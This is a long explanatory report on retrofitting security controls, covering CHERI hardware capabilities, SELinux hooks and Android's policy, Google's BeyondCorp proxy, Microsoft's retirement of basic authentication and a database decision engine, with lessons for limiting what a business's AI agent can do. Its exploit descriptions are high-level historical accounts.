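Li and colleagues examined 439 known vulnerabilities in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels and judged that CHERI would have blocked 35 percent of them without revocation and 61 percent with it, a difference of 113 use-after-free flaws. CheriBSD, the research version of FreeBSD on which most CHERI work takes place, offers revocation to ordinary programs but does not yet use it in its kernel, so 35 percent is the realistic figure for now. A kernel allocates and releases memory so often, sometimes for every network packet, that the searches revocation requires might slow it too much.

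The researchers compared CHERI with Rust on a subset of 234 flaws in Linux device drivers. Rust would have blocked 84 percent of them, and CHERI 70 percent, or 38 percent without revocation. Rust also prevents many errors involving uninitialised memory or interference between threads. But the Rust figure assumes that somebody has rewritten the drivers, which is the kind of work Android mostly avoided. CHERI would protect the old drivers with a few lines changed in each.

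A contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, was a useful test of CHERI because the organisers planted 14 memory flaws in nginx without CHERI in mind. Davis reports that CHERI's developers could test 13 of the flaws and found that CHERI mitigated all 13. The evidence is weaker for three use-after-free flaws. CHERI did not stop the program at the faulty access, so the developers had to argue from the code that an attacker could not exploit it, and one of the three flaws still leaked some information.

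CHERI cannot check whether a permitted action is sensible. The kernel study included 36 access-control flaws, such as a missing check on whether a user may change a setting, and CHERI would have blocked none of them. A wrong refund by the dental firm's agent is an error of this kind, because every memory access involved would be valid.

### Fifteen teams and a year with the new hardware

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory lent prototype boards to 15 teams from industry and universities for up to 12 months. The boards used Morello, an experimental processor that Arm built to demonstrate CHERI. The teams moved software of their own choice to the new hardware, including smart camera code, drone libraries and a Python interpreter.

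Faily (2025), in *Biting the CHERI bullet*, analysed the teams' reports and found three things that helped. The CHERI tools caught memory errors that other tools missed, code quality generally improved, and the changes were small. One library of 216,650 lines needed 39 changed lines and ten new lines for its build tools. Another team thought software was worth testing on Morello even if customers would run it on ordinary chips.

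Even so, many teams had to cut back their plans. Faily sorts the obstacles into six groups:

- Dependencies: one team could not install a Python package because the numpy and scipy libraries beneath it had not yet come to CheriBSD.
- Scarce knowledge: the documentation was scattered and often out of date, and its writers assumed readers with their own expertise.
- Missing tools: many teams lacked their usual code analysers, and one had to hunt for bugs by making the program print messages.
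- Performance: a popular framework for communication between programs at times lost 35 percent of its throughput.
- Instability: boards reset themselves or took unpredictable times to start, and faulty drivers crashed the operating system.
- Technical debt: a common build tool used the size of a pointer to tell 32-bit machines from 64-bit ones, and CHERI's 128-bit pointers broke it.

Most of these problems were outside the code that the teams were porting. The trial also did not settle how fast CHERI is, because nobody could separate the overhead of capabilities from the quirks of an experimental board. This uncertainty matters because MPX was slow, although CHERI at least avoids the table lookups that slowed MPX down.

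Stopping a program at a bad access can be dangerous if the program is flying a drone. Teams therefore had to write code to recover from the new exceptions, some of which came from behaviour that had been harmless on older processors.

Faily also describes a deadlock between suppliers. Software companies want evidence that moving to CHERI will pay off before they invest, and chip companies want evidence that customers will buy the hardware. Each side depends on the other to produce that evidence. The British government paid for much of the early work, including Morello, partly to break this deadlock.

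### Chips and standards in late 2026

Morello is still a prototype, and Arm made only a limited number. The commercial products furthest along use CHERIoT, a version that Microsoft designed for small devices. Version 1.0 of the CHERIoT design came out in November 2025 (CHERIoT, 2025). At that time, the British company SCI Semiconductor was waiting for its first ICENI chips to come back from the factory and planned mass production for 2026. In September 2026, Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026) reported new funding to increase production, but in November Hackett's *SCI Semiconductor* (2026) still described the ICENI range as under development. ICENI chips are microcontrollers, the small processors inside appliances and industrial equipment, so a firm could not run its billing database on one.

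Larger chips depend on a common standard, which is behind schedule. RISC-V International's *CHERI Ratification Plan* scheduled final approval for 29 September 2025. In May 2026 the draft still carried a warning that anything in it could change, though RISC-V International expected few changes. ServeTheHome lists the four base instruction sets that RISC-V has ratified, and neither CHERI version is among them. According to Davis, several designs for 64-bit CHERI processors were nearly ready for manufacture in March 2026, but the first would be too limited for software as large as Chromium.

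Compiler and operating system support is being added in stages. In January 2026, Richardson (2026) was still proposing initial support for the new RISC-V instructions in the LLVM compiler. FreeBSD's developers aim to include CHERI in version 16 and plan to add the patches against use-after-free between March and June 2027. Old and protected programs will be able to run side by side on the same machine, so an owner can convert the old ones one at a time.

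### What this means for agents

An agent could have something like a capability too. For the dental-software firm, it might be a token that permits one refund of up to $480 on one payment and nothing else. The scaffold would attach it to the tool call in place of the engineer's password, and the agent could not alter it to cover another payment. Changing the scaffold might take an afternoon, but the billing database, the ticket system and every library that connects to them would have to accept such tokens, and the firm does not write most of that software. Its engineers would also need tools to issue the tokens and to work out why the database had rejected one.

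CHERI shows how long that can take even when the design is sound and each program needs few changes. Google's library checks protect less than CHERI, but they needed no new chips. The firm can likewise put a refund limit in its scaffold now and replace it with tokens once its suppliers support them. When the firm starts to enforce the limit, the check should refuse any request it does not recognise. MPX allowed what it did not recognise, to stay compatible with old code, and so gave up its protection wherever new code interacted with old code.

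## What happened when operating systems gained access control after the fact?

An operating system's access control decides whether a program may open a file or change a setting, which memory protection such as CHERI does not do. On a traditional Linux machine, a file's owner decides who may read it, and programs that run as the administrator, called root, can ignore almost all such restrictions. Under mandatory access control, one policy covers the whole machine, and even root's programs must obey it. In December 2000, the US National Security Agency (NSA) released Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), which adds mandatory access control to Linux. Some administrators of ordinary Linux machines switched it off when it got in their way. Android, which also runs on Linux, has enforced it in full since version 5.0.

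### Hooks in the Linux kernel

SELinux began as a set of changes to the kernel's source code, and several rival projects had also modified the kernel. At a meeting of kernel developers, Linus Torvalds, who leads the work on Linux, seemed to accept that the kernel needed this kind of access control but did not want to choose between the projects. Wright, Cowan and colleagues (2002) describe in *Linux Security Modules* how they added hooks, points in the existing kernel code where a check can run before an operation goes ahead. Each project could then supply its own policy as a module that connects to the hooks.

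When a program tries to create a directory, for example, the kernel finds the parent directory and runs its ordinary permission checks. It then calls the hook, passing it the parent directory, the new name and the requested permissions. If the module denies the request, the kernel returns an error and creates nothing. If the module allows it, the kernel creates the directory and calls a second hook, where the module can attach a security label to the directory for use in later checks.

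It was easier to add a check at the system call interface, where programs send their requests to the kernel, because a module could intercept the requests there without any change to the kernel. But a check there has only what the program supplied, such as a file name, and another program may make that name refer to a different file before the kernel opens it. A hook deeper in the kernel has access to the file itself. But as Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002) point out in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, it is harder to verify that hooks scattered through the kernel cover everything.

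Most of the hooks let a module refuse something the kernel would have allowed, but not allow something the kernel has refused. Wright and colleagues considered moving all of the kernel's permission logic into modules, which would have been more flexible. They decided against it because that logic was mixed up with error handling, and separating the two would almost certainly have created new security bugs.

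The hooks alone slowed the system only slightly. Compiling the Linux kernel, a common speed test, took at most 0.3 percent longer. A web server handled 5 to 7 percent fewer connections per second, mostly because of hooks in the network code that Wright and colleagues had not yet optimised. With SELinux's policy loaded as well, it handled 16 to 21 percent fewer.

### Checks that were missing or came too early

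Developers had placed all of these hooks by hand. In *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002) examined whether a program could reach a sensitive operation without passing one. They automatically marked each sensitive object, such as a file or a network connection, as "unchecked" where a function first obtained it. Passing a hook changed the mark to "checked". An analysis tool then followed the chains of function calls and reported every chain in which an unchecked object could reach code that used it.

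The tool reported 524 such chains in four parts of the kernel. Most were false alarms, often in code that only counted how many programs were using a file. Excluding functions of this kind left 126. Zhang and colleagues found only a couple of errors that an attacker could exploit, fewer than they had expected, and they demonstrated an attack on one of them. It involved file locks, which a program uses to keep others from changing a file at the same time:

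1. A program opens one of its own files, to which the kernel assigns the number 3, and another file that it may only read. It asks the kernel to lock file 3.
2. The kernel looks up number 3 and finds the program's own file, and the hook approves.
3. Before the kernel sets the lock, a second thread of the program makes number 3 refer to the other file.
4. The kernel looks up number 3 again and locks the other file, which the hook never checked.

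Login programs try to lock a file that anybody can read, so an attacker might have been able to interfere with logins. Linux without the new hooks did not have this flaw, because its own check came after the second lookup. Later kernel versions fixed it.

The analysis also showed that a program could copy a file into its memory and keep reading it there after losing permission, although a hook checked every ordinary read. The kernel developers had accepted this gap and responded by documenting it. Other gaps arose because the kernel sometimes acts without a request from a program. For example, when a program crashes, the kernel can save the program's memory to a file. A hook checked the creation of that file but not the writes that followed, although each write by a user's program would have been checked.

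Errors in hook placement can go unnoticed for years. One hook in the Linux kernel runs when a program changes which process receives signals about a file. The kernel called this hook without a lock, so two simultaneous requests could leave the security module and the kernel with different information about who owned the file's signals. Salaün described this flaw in *fs*, a fix to the kernel's file system code submitted in August 2024, and traced it to a version of Linux from 2005.

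### A procedure for finding every place

Placing the kernel hooks by hand took about two years, as did the NSA's retrofit of the X server. Ganapathy and colleagues wanted to automate most of that work. Their six-step procedure amounts to listing the sensitive operations, finding where the code performs them, and inserting a check at each place.

People have to list the sensitive operations. For the X server, the NSA's project had already identified 59, including 22 on windows, such as creating a window or displaying it on the screen. But the descriptions were informal, and nobody had recorded which lines of code carried out each operation.

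To find those lines, the researchers made the server perform an operation while a tool recorded what the code did. Just starting the server, opening and closing a terminal window, and shutting down again produced 10,459 entries. They narrowed this down by comparing recordings. Opening a terminal and opening a browser both create a window, while moving a terminal does not. The code that creates windows must therefore be in

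(open terminal ∩ open browser) − move terminal

which means everything that ran in both of the first two recordings, minus anything that also ran in the third. Comparisons like this left a person with about 15 functions to inspect for each operation. Creating a window turned out to mean calling one particular function. Displaying a window had a less obvious signature, a combination of two changes to the server's data.

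A second tool searched the whole program for these signatures and inserted a check wherever one appeared. Each check passed the requesting program, the window and the operation to the reference monitor. The developer still had to connect the monitor to a policy and decide what the server should do after a refusal. In a 2007 presentation, Ganapathy called handling refusals gracefully the main challenge.

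With the tools, the retrofit took a few hours of manual work and slowed the server by an average of 2 percent. That time isn't directly comparable to the NSA's two years, because the researchers started from the NSA's list, covered only the window operations, and wrote policies against just two attacks. Their tools could also miss code that never ran during a recording. A later version needed no list and proposed 115 candidate signatures for the core of the X server. Ganapathy matched 59 of these to known operations and thought the rest were probably sensitive too, so the original list may have been incomplete.

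### Why the operating system could not see a paste

The X server needed its own security checks even though SELinux could already control the programs that used it. Ganapathy and colleagues explain why with an example. Two users, one cleared for top-secret material and one without clearance, have terminal windows open on the same X server. The operating system prevents the uncleared user from opening the other's files. But someone can still leak text by cutting it from the top-secret window and pasting it into the other, without opening a forbidden file.

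The operating system can observe only the messages between each program and the X server, which programs need to display anything. To recognise a paste, it would have to interpret the X server's message format and keep track of its internal data. The server handles cutting and pasting in separate functions, and the researchers put a check in each. They allowed a paste only into a window with the same or a higher security level, and tested this rule with three levels. An older security extension for the X server could not have enforced the rule, because it divided programs only into trusted and untrusted.

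### Turning SELinux off

Once the hooks were in place, somebody had to write a policy for them. The policy in Fedora, a free version of Linux, had 96,010 rules that each allowed some kind of access. It was meant to enforce least privilege on machines that people used in very different ways, so administrators often had to adapt it to their own software. If a rule it needed was missing, a program stopped working.

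Most Fedora users seem to have left SELinux on in 2008, but the usage figures are hard to interpret. In February, *SELinux smolt stats* (Vazquez-Abrams, 2008) discussed figures in which SELinux was off on 53.3 percent of the Fedora machines that sent in data. However, *Fedora (again) forces me to disable SELinux* (Morris, 2008) explained that the count treated machines that did not report their SELinux status as having it off. By December, 85.5 percent had it enabled, according to figures posted in *SElinux on upgraded machines* (Anderson, 2008). The total number of machines had halved by then, which suggests that much of the increase came from a change in counting. In the December figures, about one machine in seven still had no mandatory access control.

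On a Fedora developers' mailing list in 2006, one participant, Andrew, listed the reasons people gave for switching off SELinux. Some had found a real problem with it but lacked the tools or training to fix it. Others blamed it for a configuration mistake they had since corrected by hand. He added that a sizable number of people probably did not want more security. More recently, ADMIN Magazine's *Fedora Considering a Big Change to SELinux* reported that developers might still disable SELinux when it stopped an application from running.

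The switch that let administrators disable SELinux on a running machine was itself a weakness, because it required the kernel to keep its table of hooks changeable, and an attacker who got into the kernel could change the table too. The Fedora Project's *Remove support for SELinux runtime disable* proposed removing the switch so that the kernel could lock the hooks after start-up. LWN reports that the kernel's developers phased out the switch, declaring it obsolete in 2020, then making anyone who used it wait five seconds, later 15, and finally preparing to remove it. Administrators can still disable SELinux when they start the machine, or put it in log-only mode while the machine is running.

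### A small policy for Android

*Security Enhanced (SE) Android* describes how Smalley and Craig, working at the NSA, brought SELinux to Android. Android already gave each app its own user account so that the kernel would keep apps out of each other's files. But several background services ran as root, and a flaw in any one of them could give an attacker control of the whole phone.

Android apps communicate through a messaging system called Binder, which ordinary Linux versions do not use, and the kernel's security hooks did not cover it. Smalley and Craig added hooks to control which programs may exchange messages and what access they may pass to each other. The kernel can control which programs may contact the service that starts apps, but it cannot distinguish between the commands those programs send, so that service, which runs outside the kernel, had to check the commands itself.

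They tried to extend the same policy to Android's higher-level permissions and gave up. At that level, a request often passes through several components, and the last one needs the original requester's identity. Passing that identity through every step would have required extensive changes and caused problems for existing apps. Instead, they built a separate check that runs when the user installs an app and compares the app's requested permissions with a policy.

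For the kernel, Smalley and Craig wrote a policy from scratch with 1,251 rules that allow access. Fedora's policy had about 77 times as many. The Android policy could be this small because Android phones run a more uniform set of system software and because its goals were modest. It confined the privileged services and kept apps apart from each other and from the system. App developers did not have to write any rules, and users would normally never notice the policy.

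### From logging to enforcement

SELinux can run in log-only mode for some programs while it enforces the rules on others. Android's developers used this to introduce it in stages, which Smalley, in *Security Enhancements (SE) for Android*, sets out:

- Android 4.3, in July 2013, logged violations and blocked nothing.
- Android 4.4, on 31 October 2013, enforced the policy on four privileged services, which install apps, manage the network, manage storage and start apps. For apps, it still only logged violations.
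- Android 5.0 enforced the policy on everything, according to the Android Open Source Project.

Samsung moved faster on its own phones. In October 2013, a Galaxy S4 update made the phone block policy violations by any program instead of only logging them. Samsung had adapted the policy from the NSA's.

Enforcing rules achieves little if they allow nearly everything, as the rules for many programs did at first. In *Protecting the Android TCB with SELinux*, Smalley counted the groups of programs with properly restrictive rules on one phone model. There were 4 out of 47 in Android 4.4, 49 out of 61 in a preview of the next version, and 62 out of 65 in the development code later in 2014. Over the same period, the developers also reduced what the remaining groups could do.

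The logs helped developers write rules, but they could also mislead. A standard tool turns each logged violation into a rule that would allow it, and Smalley warned developers not to add these rules blindly. Most violations came from a wrong label on a program or file, which called for correcting the label. In one case, a service needed to write directly to part of a phone's storage. The obvious rule would have given it access to all such storage. The policy would not compile with that rule because it conflicted with a "neverallow" rule, which lists things that no other rule may permit. The solution was to give the two sections used by the phone's modem their own label and allow the service to write only there.

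Phone makers could add rules for their own hardware, but from version 4.4 Android's compatibility requirements made them keep SELinux on and enforcing. Fedora had no comparable way to stop an administrator from switching it off.

### What the policy stopped and what it cost

Smalley and Craig tested their version of Android against seven published exploits that gave an attacker root access. They wrote the initial policy before reading about any of these exploits, so they had not tailored it to the test.

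| Exploit | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GingerBreak | sends a crafted message to the storage service | blocked at several points |
| Exploid | uses a similar flaw in the service that manages devices | blocked in at least two ways |
| Zimperlich | makes the service that starts apps fail to give up its root identity | ran as root, but without root's powers |
| RageAgainstTheCage | uses a similar flaw in the debugging service | ran as root, but without root's powers |
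| KillingInTheNameOf | makes protected system settings writable | blocked |
| psneuter | makes the settings unreadable, so that the phone treats a security setting as off | changed the settings, but gained none of root's powers |
| mempodroid | tricks a root program into overwriting its own memory | contained at first, and blocked after a rule was added for that program |

For GingerBreak, they also tested how much protection remained after the first block. Each time the policy stopped the exploit, they added a rule allowing the blocked step and ran the exploit again. The policy stopped it from reading information about its target, from opening the kind of connection it needed, and from getting the storage service to run its code. Even after they allowed these steps and others, the root command line that the exploit opened gave the attacker no more permissions than before.

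The policy gave each app and its files a separate category. This would also have protected users of Skype, Opera Mobile and Lookout, which had mistakenly left private files open to every other app. But Smalley's 2014 slides show that the official Android policy did not yet use those categories, so phones running it lacked this protection.

Some evidence also comes from phones in use. Android 4.4's rules for the storage service prevented attackers from exploiting a flaw that had been there since 2010 and wasn't fixed until version 4.4.3. Smalley and Craig acknowledge that the policy can't stop anything it allows, and that it offers little protection against most kernel flaws.

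Adding access control created little overhead. The main system software grew by 0.07 percent, and most speed tests showed no clear difference over 200 runs. The largest slowdown was in creating 1,000 empty files, which took 0.44 seconds instead of 0.38 because the phone had to label each one. The developers took these measurements themselves, but they used standard test apps that anyone could download.

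### Finding the paths and writing the rules for an agent

In these retrofits, inserting a check took a few lines of code, but finding every path to a sensitive operation and writing a policy that people would accept were much harder. The dental-software firm should expect the same. Before its engineer adds a check to the scaffold, she needs a list of operations worth checking, such as issuing a refund, writing a credit note or deleting a record.

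She could then use the comparison method from the X server. On a test copy of the system, she would have the agent answer a billing question, then process a refund, and compare the two logs. Entries that appear only in the second log belong to the refund. Like the X server recordings, the logs would miss any method the agent did not use during the test, and an agent with shell access has many ways to process a refund.

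The check also has to run where refunds can be distinguished from other actions. The operating system on the agent's machine can detect only a connection to the billing database, much as SELinux could detect only messages to the X server. The scaffold must also send exactly the request that passed the check. If a colleague approves a refund for "the latest payment on this ticket" and the scaffold looks up the latest payment again before sending the money, a new payment could arrive in between, and the clinic would get a refund that nobody approved.

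Android's policy is a better model than Fedora's. The firm could write one short set of rules for all of its agents, enforce the rules on refunds and deletions first, and only log the rest. A person would have to judge each rule drawn from the logs. A few fixed prohibitions, such as a ban on deleting billing tables, could work like Android's "neverallow" rules, with an automatic test to reject any rule change that conflicts with them. The firm must also decide what happens after a refusal. A refused refund should go to a person who can deal with it, because if the agent just stops, a clinic waits for its money and somebody will be tempted to switch the check off.

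## How did companies add access control to old business systems?

A company that bought its payroll program fifteen years ago usually doesn't control the code, so it can't add hooks as Linux and Android developers did. The supplier may have closed or lost interest in the product, and the staff who understood the program may have left. Companies in this position have added access control outside the program, using three main methods.

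One way to add access control to an old system without changing the application is to put a proxy in front of it. A proxy is a program that receives requests meant for another program, checks them, and passes on the ones it accepts.

Another method is to move the application's login to a central identity service. The service checks who the user is and issues a token, a temporary electronic pass that the application accepts instead of a password. The company can then require a second proof of identity, or remove a departing employee's access, in one place. But many old applications cannot accept tokens.

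A company can also connect the application's database to a decision engine, a separate program that holds the access policy. The database sends the engine the details of a request and enforces the engine's decision, so the rules cover every application that uses the database.

Google put a proxy in front of most of its internal software, and Microsoft moved millions of email customers to token-based logins. A good recent example for decision engines is a research prototype.

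### Google stops trusting its office network

Google, like most companies, used to trust its office network. Computers in the building could connect directly to internal applications, and employees elsewhere used a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that in effect put their laptops on the office network. An intruder who got onto that network had much the same access. Google later replaced this model with BeyondCorp. *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a BeyondCorp web page, names a 2009 attack called Operation Aurora as the trigger. Saltonstall (2017), in *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN*, dates the start of the project to 2010.

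Under BeyondCorp, being in the office gives an employee no special access. Ward and Beyer (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, describe what happens when an engineer opens Google's code review application:

1. Her laptop sends the request to the proxy, along with a certificate that identifies the laptop.
2. The proxy finds no current login for her and redirects her to the central login service. She enters her password and a second proof of identity, and the service issues a short-lived token.
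3. The proxy checks that she belongs to the engineering group, that Google manages the laptop, and that both have a high enough trust level.
4. If every check succeeds, the proxy forwards the request to the application. It repeats the checks for each later request.

The proxy enforces only broad rules, such as a ban on submitting source code from poorly maintained laptops. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) recommends leaving finer decisions, such as whether a user may edit a particular record, to the application. The application must also be sure that a request came through the proxy, so the two prove their identities to each other and encrypt their traffic.

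A single proxy also gave Google one place to keep logs and make emergency changes. When a flaw in some Chrome plug-ins put employees at risk, Google added a rule that sent outdated browsers to a page with update instructions. The rule took effect across the company within 30 minutes.

### An inventory of every device

The proxy's decisions depend on accurate information about each laptop. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes an inventory that combined more than 15 data sources and received about three million changes a day. Google used this inventory to assign each device to a trust tier. An encrypted laptop with the latest security updates might qualify for sensitive applications, while one that lacked a critical update might connect only to repair services.

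Combining the sources was difficult because they identified the same laptop in different ways. One used the laptop's serial number, another the serial number of its hard drive, and a third the address of its network card. Repair staff also moved parts between machines, so one record could describe two laptops. Errors in a tiny fraction of records could lock hundreds or thousands of employees out of their applications. To catch such errors, Google ran invented records through the system and checked that each received the right tier.

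### Testing the new rules on live traffic

Google considered blocking direct access to one application after another on the old network, but decided that this would be hard to coordinate and would put employees' work at risk. So it built a second network with the final rules already in place. Computers on this network could connect to internal servers only through the proxy and similar checkpoints. Google moved computers to it as they became ready. *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) explains how Google judged readiness.

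Engineers first analysed a sample of the traffic on the old network. They then installed a simulator on employees' computers that checked each computer's traffic against the new network's rules. The simulator first ran in log-only mode. In enforcement mode it also blocked traffic that broke the rules, but an employee who had problems could switch it back.

According to Ward and Beyer, Google first looked for computers on which more than 99.9 percent of traffic complied with the new rules for 30 days straight. It then enforced the rules on those above 99.99 percent. If one of these ran for another 30 days without problems, it was a strong candidate to move to the new network. For a computer that made 100,000 connections in a month, the 99.99 percent threshold would allow fewer than ten failures. Even one failure could matter if it stopped the monthly payroll, so the percentage alone could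 not show that a move was safe.

Google moved employees in groups based on their jobs, because people in the same department, such as finance or sales, tend to use the same applications. It began with a small pilot near the project team and left critical work until it had a record of success. Once the web applications were behind the proxy, an automated process moved more than half of Google's computers within a year. But new computers still started on the old network, where employees could come to depend on direct access. Google therefore made the new network the default and moved whole sites at a time, with exceptions for people whose jobs required incompatible software.

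Problems caused by BeyondCorp fell from 0.8 to 0.3 percent of the issues that Google's technical support handled. Peck and colleagues also report 30 percent fewer support issues than for comparable internal changes. These figures measure disruption, not how many attacks BeyondCorp prevented.

Google also had an easier task than most companies would. According to Google (2019), most of its internal services were already web-based and listed in an inventory. Moving one often took only a change to its entry in the domain name system, the directory that translates web names into network addresses. A company that relies on old desktop programs would need much more work to move each one.

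### Exceptions that lasted for years

Some of Google's software did not work with the proxy. Computer-aided design programs, for example, depended on shared network drives, and other tools had to contact licence servers directly. Google built encrypted tunnels for some of these programs and granted exceptions for others. In 2016, Osborn and colleagues reported that every exception for a service had an owner and an expiry date. A year later, Peck and colleagues wrote that Google opened temporary routes for essential services only if there was a concrete plan to replace them.

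Many exceptions lasted far longer than planned. *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, O'Malley and Saltonstall, 2023) reports that full-time employees could grant themselves an exception by choosing from a list of incompatible tasks, because Google had too many staff to approve each request by hand. The new network also allowed direct connections to printers, other computers' command lines, and emergency chat servers.

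After the early success, managers lost interest and the remaining work lacked funding. Google shut down the analysis that had identified incompatible software. The number of people with exceptions grew, and the BeyondCorp team knew less about what those people needed. Gonçalves and colleagues now advise that exceptions should at least expire and require renewal, which suggests that many of Google's did not.

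To finish the job, a new team worked through the exempted groups one at a time. It found the support staff responsible for each group's software, tested a replacement with them, announced a date, and moved people to it over several days. Anyone could opt out temporarily but had to describe the work that the change would interrupt, and these descriptions revealed software the team had missed.

The team also closed the direct routes. It moved printing to a cloud service, sent command-line connections through a separate proxy, and put the emergency chat servers behind the main proxy. As a compromise, it moved some of the remaining users to the VPN. Access through the VPN still depended on trusting the network, but each permitted type of traffic had a known owner. In 2023, thirteen years after the project began, Google was still replacing some of those VPN connections.

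### Microsoft retires an old login

Unlike Google, which could order its own employees to change, Microsoft had to move millions of customers off an old login method. Its hosted email service, Exchange Online, accepted basic authentication, in which a program sends a username and password with every request and often stores them on the device. Microsoft's *Deprecation of Basic authentication in Exchange Online* explains that basic authentication makes it difficult, and sometimes impossible, to require a second proof of identity. The replacement, modern authentication, uses tokens that expire and work only for a particular application.

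Attackers exploited basic authentication by password spraying, or trying common passwords on many accounts so that no single account locks. In *Switch to Modern Authentication in Exchange Online* (2022), the US cybersecurity agency CISA cites Microsoft's figure that more than 99 percent of these attacks used older login protocols.

Greg Taylor ran Microsoft's shutdown of Basic authentication in Exchange Online. In his October 2022 talk, *Turning things off is harder than it looks*, he said it started with about 70 million accounts in 4 million customer organisations. o365reports' *Deprecation of Basic Authentication in Exchange Online* (2019) covers the first announcement, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Basic Authentication for All Exchange Online Tenants Stops in October 2022* (2021) covers the later deadline of October 2022. In May 2022, Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft To End Basic Authentication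 for Exchange Online in October* (2022) quoted Microsoft as ruling out any exceptions after October. In September, however, Microsoft offered customers three more months in *Basic Authentication Deprecation in Exchange Online* (2022).

| Date | Microsoft's action |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | Announces the end of basic authentication |
| Early 2021 | Starts switching it off for customers who do not use it |
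| September 2021 | Restarts the programme, with a deadline of October 2022 |
| May 2022 | Says it will grant no exceptions after October |
| September 2022 | Lets customers keep or restore it until the end of December |
| October 2022 | Starts switching it off for customers who still use it |
| January 2023 | Starts switching it off permanently |

Taylor gives two reasons for the earlier postponements: use had not fallen enough, and then the pandemic came.

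His team started with customers who were unlikely to notice. If an organisation never used an email protocol, the team switched off basic authentication for that protocol, which closed a possible route for attackers. The team made tens of millions of these changes, and very few customers reversed them. The usage records were imperfect, though, because, as Microsoft acknowledged, rare connections are hard to detect.

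The team also changed a setting that had kept many copies of the Outlook email program on basic authentication, although 96 percent of those copies supported the newer method. Outlook's use of basic authentication fell by at least half in four weeks. iPhones had been copying the old login settings to each new phone. Apple helped move them to the newer method by changing its software to use the stored password once to get a token and then delete the password.

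Small customers rarely read Microsoft's notices. In early 2022, the team switched off basic authentication for certain email protocols at 20,000 organisations for 36 hours. Nobody seemed to notice, so the team expanded the trial until some customers complained. Taylor used the number of customers who switched a protocol back on to judge whether the project was moving too fast.

About 20,000 customers asked for more time in September 2022, and by late October about 30,000 had restored at least one protocol. They were a small share of all customers, but some of the disruption was serious. Practical 365's *Four-Year Campaign to Eradicate Basic Authentication* describes an ambulance service whose crews stopped receiving emailed pick-up instructions until administrators found the cause and restored the protocol.

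By July 2023, basic authentication had almost disappeared from the protocols in the programme. Practical 365 reports that daily connections fell from about 70 million to nearly zero, although Taylor's talk gives 70 million as the number of accounts. Microsoft (2022) reported 67 percent fewer compromised accounts among customers that had disabled basic authentication, but the effect on break-ins is harder to measure because those customers may have been more careful in other ways too.

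Microsoft left out SMTP AUTH, a method of sending email that many office scanners and printers use, because some of those devices can only be updated by replacing them. It later planned to end basic authentication for SMTP AUTH in September 2025, then moved the date to April 2026. Neowin's *Microsoft has an update on Exchange Online Basic Auth removal* quotes its message to customers: "Expect no further delays beyond this date." In January 2026, Microsoft announced another delay in *Updated Exchange Online SMTP AUTH Basic Authentication Deprecation Timeline* (2026), so customers who ignored the earlier deadlines can still use basic authentication so far. Microsoft now plans to switch it off by default at the end of December 2026, but administrators will be able to switch it back on. In the second half of 2027, Microsoft will announce a final date for ending it.

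### Roles and the work of defining them

A better login shows who is making a request, but the company still has to decide what that person may do. Under role-based access control, an administrator gives permissions to a role, such as "billing clerk", and then assigns people to it. If 100 clerks each need the same 20 permissions, the administrator makes 20 grants and 100 assignments instead of 2,000 separate grants.

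Most databases already include commands for creating roles, so the software may cost a company almost nothing extra. The larger expense is finding out what access each job requires. eWeek's *Google Outlines Best Practices for Zero-Trust Data Access Controls* reports that Google had to restructure its hierarchy of job roles and redefine job classifications for BeyondCorp. Its staff had to decide, for example, who needs to see source code or internal bug reports. Managers have to make these decisions for each department, and again when jobs change.

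Roles also multiply when access depends on circumstances. *ARCADE* (Yelisetty, Sural and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of Alice, a cardiologist who should see only cardiology patients' records, only between 8:00 and 16:00, and only from the hospital's network. A hospital with ten departments, three shifts and separate rules for on-site and remote work could need 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 roles for its doctors alone. Administrators often create one role for all cardiologists instead and let them read every record at any hour.

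Attribute-based access control avoids this by checking the facts when each request is made. One rule can allow access if the doctor's department matches the patient's and the request comes during the doctor's shift and from the hospital's network. The databases MySQL and PostgreSQL have no built-in way to express the whole rule.

### Attaching a decision engine to a database

ARCADE adds such rules to both databases by connecting them to Cedar, an external engine. Yelisetty and colleagues rejected a proxy because anyone with direct access to the database could bypass it. They wrote about 2,600 lines of code for the two add-ons together and roughly 800 more inside the databases.

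MySQL checks permissions in about 15 separate functions, and each needed a hook. In PostgreSQL, the permission checks all pass through a single function, so one hook was enough for access decisions. A later version of either database could add a path without a hook, so the owner would have to test each new release. Some administrative commands in MySQL already fall outside ARCADE's checks.

When a query arrives, the database checks its own permissions. If they allow the query, it runs without a call to Cedar. If they don't, the add-on sends Cedar the user, the operation, the table, and details such as the time and network address. Cedar can then allow the query anyway, whereas most Linux hooks can only block requests that would otherwise be allowed.

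Yelisetty and colleagues chose this order so that a faulty or compromised engine could not lock out people who already had access. If Cedar crashes or cannot be reached, the database's refusal stands, as it did in every failure they simulated. But installing ARCADE also takes no access away from anyone, so the hospital must revoke the cardiologists' broad permission before the new rule has any effect on them.

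On a standard test of business transactions, ARCADE reduced throughput by 3.9 percent in MySQL and 1.3 percent in PostgreSQL. In a more demanding MySQL test with 16 simultaneous connections, throughput fell by 15.6 percent. The engine handled 1,000 requests a second well, but at 1,200 a typical request waited more than a second. A busy company would therefore need several copies of the engine. These are laboratory results for a prototype, so they don't show how much work it would take to replace years of accumulated permissions at a hospital.

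A database may also lack the reason for a request. *Contextual and Granular Policy Enforcement in Database-backed Applications* (Bichhawat, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) presents Estrela, which applies rules inside a web application's framework. Estrela can treat a record differently if a doctor opens it through the emergency page. It worked on applications of 1,000 to 80,000 lines with few changes, but a company can't use it on the old payroll program because it requires access to the application's code.

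### Closing the direct routes to the database

Google moved each application behind the proxy in three stages. At first, employees connected to the application directly from the old network. Then the proxy handled connections from elsewhere, but employees on the old network could still connect directly. In the last stage, every connection went through the proxy. Before that stage, an intruder on the old network could avoid the new checks by connecting directly.

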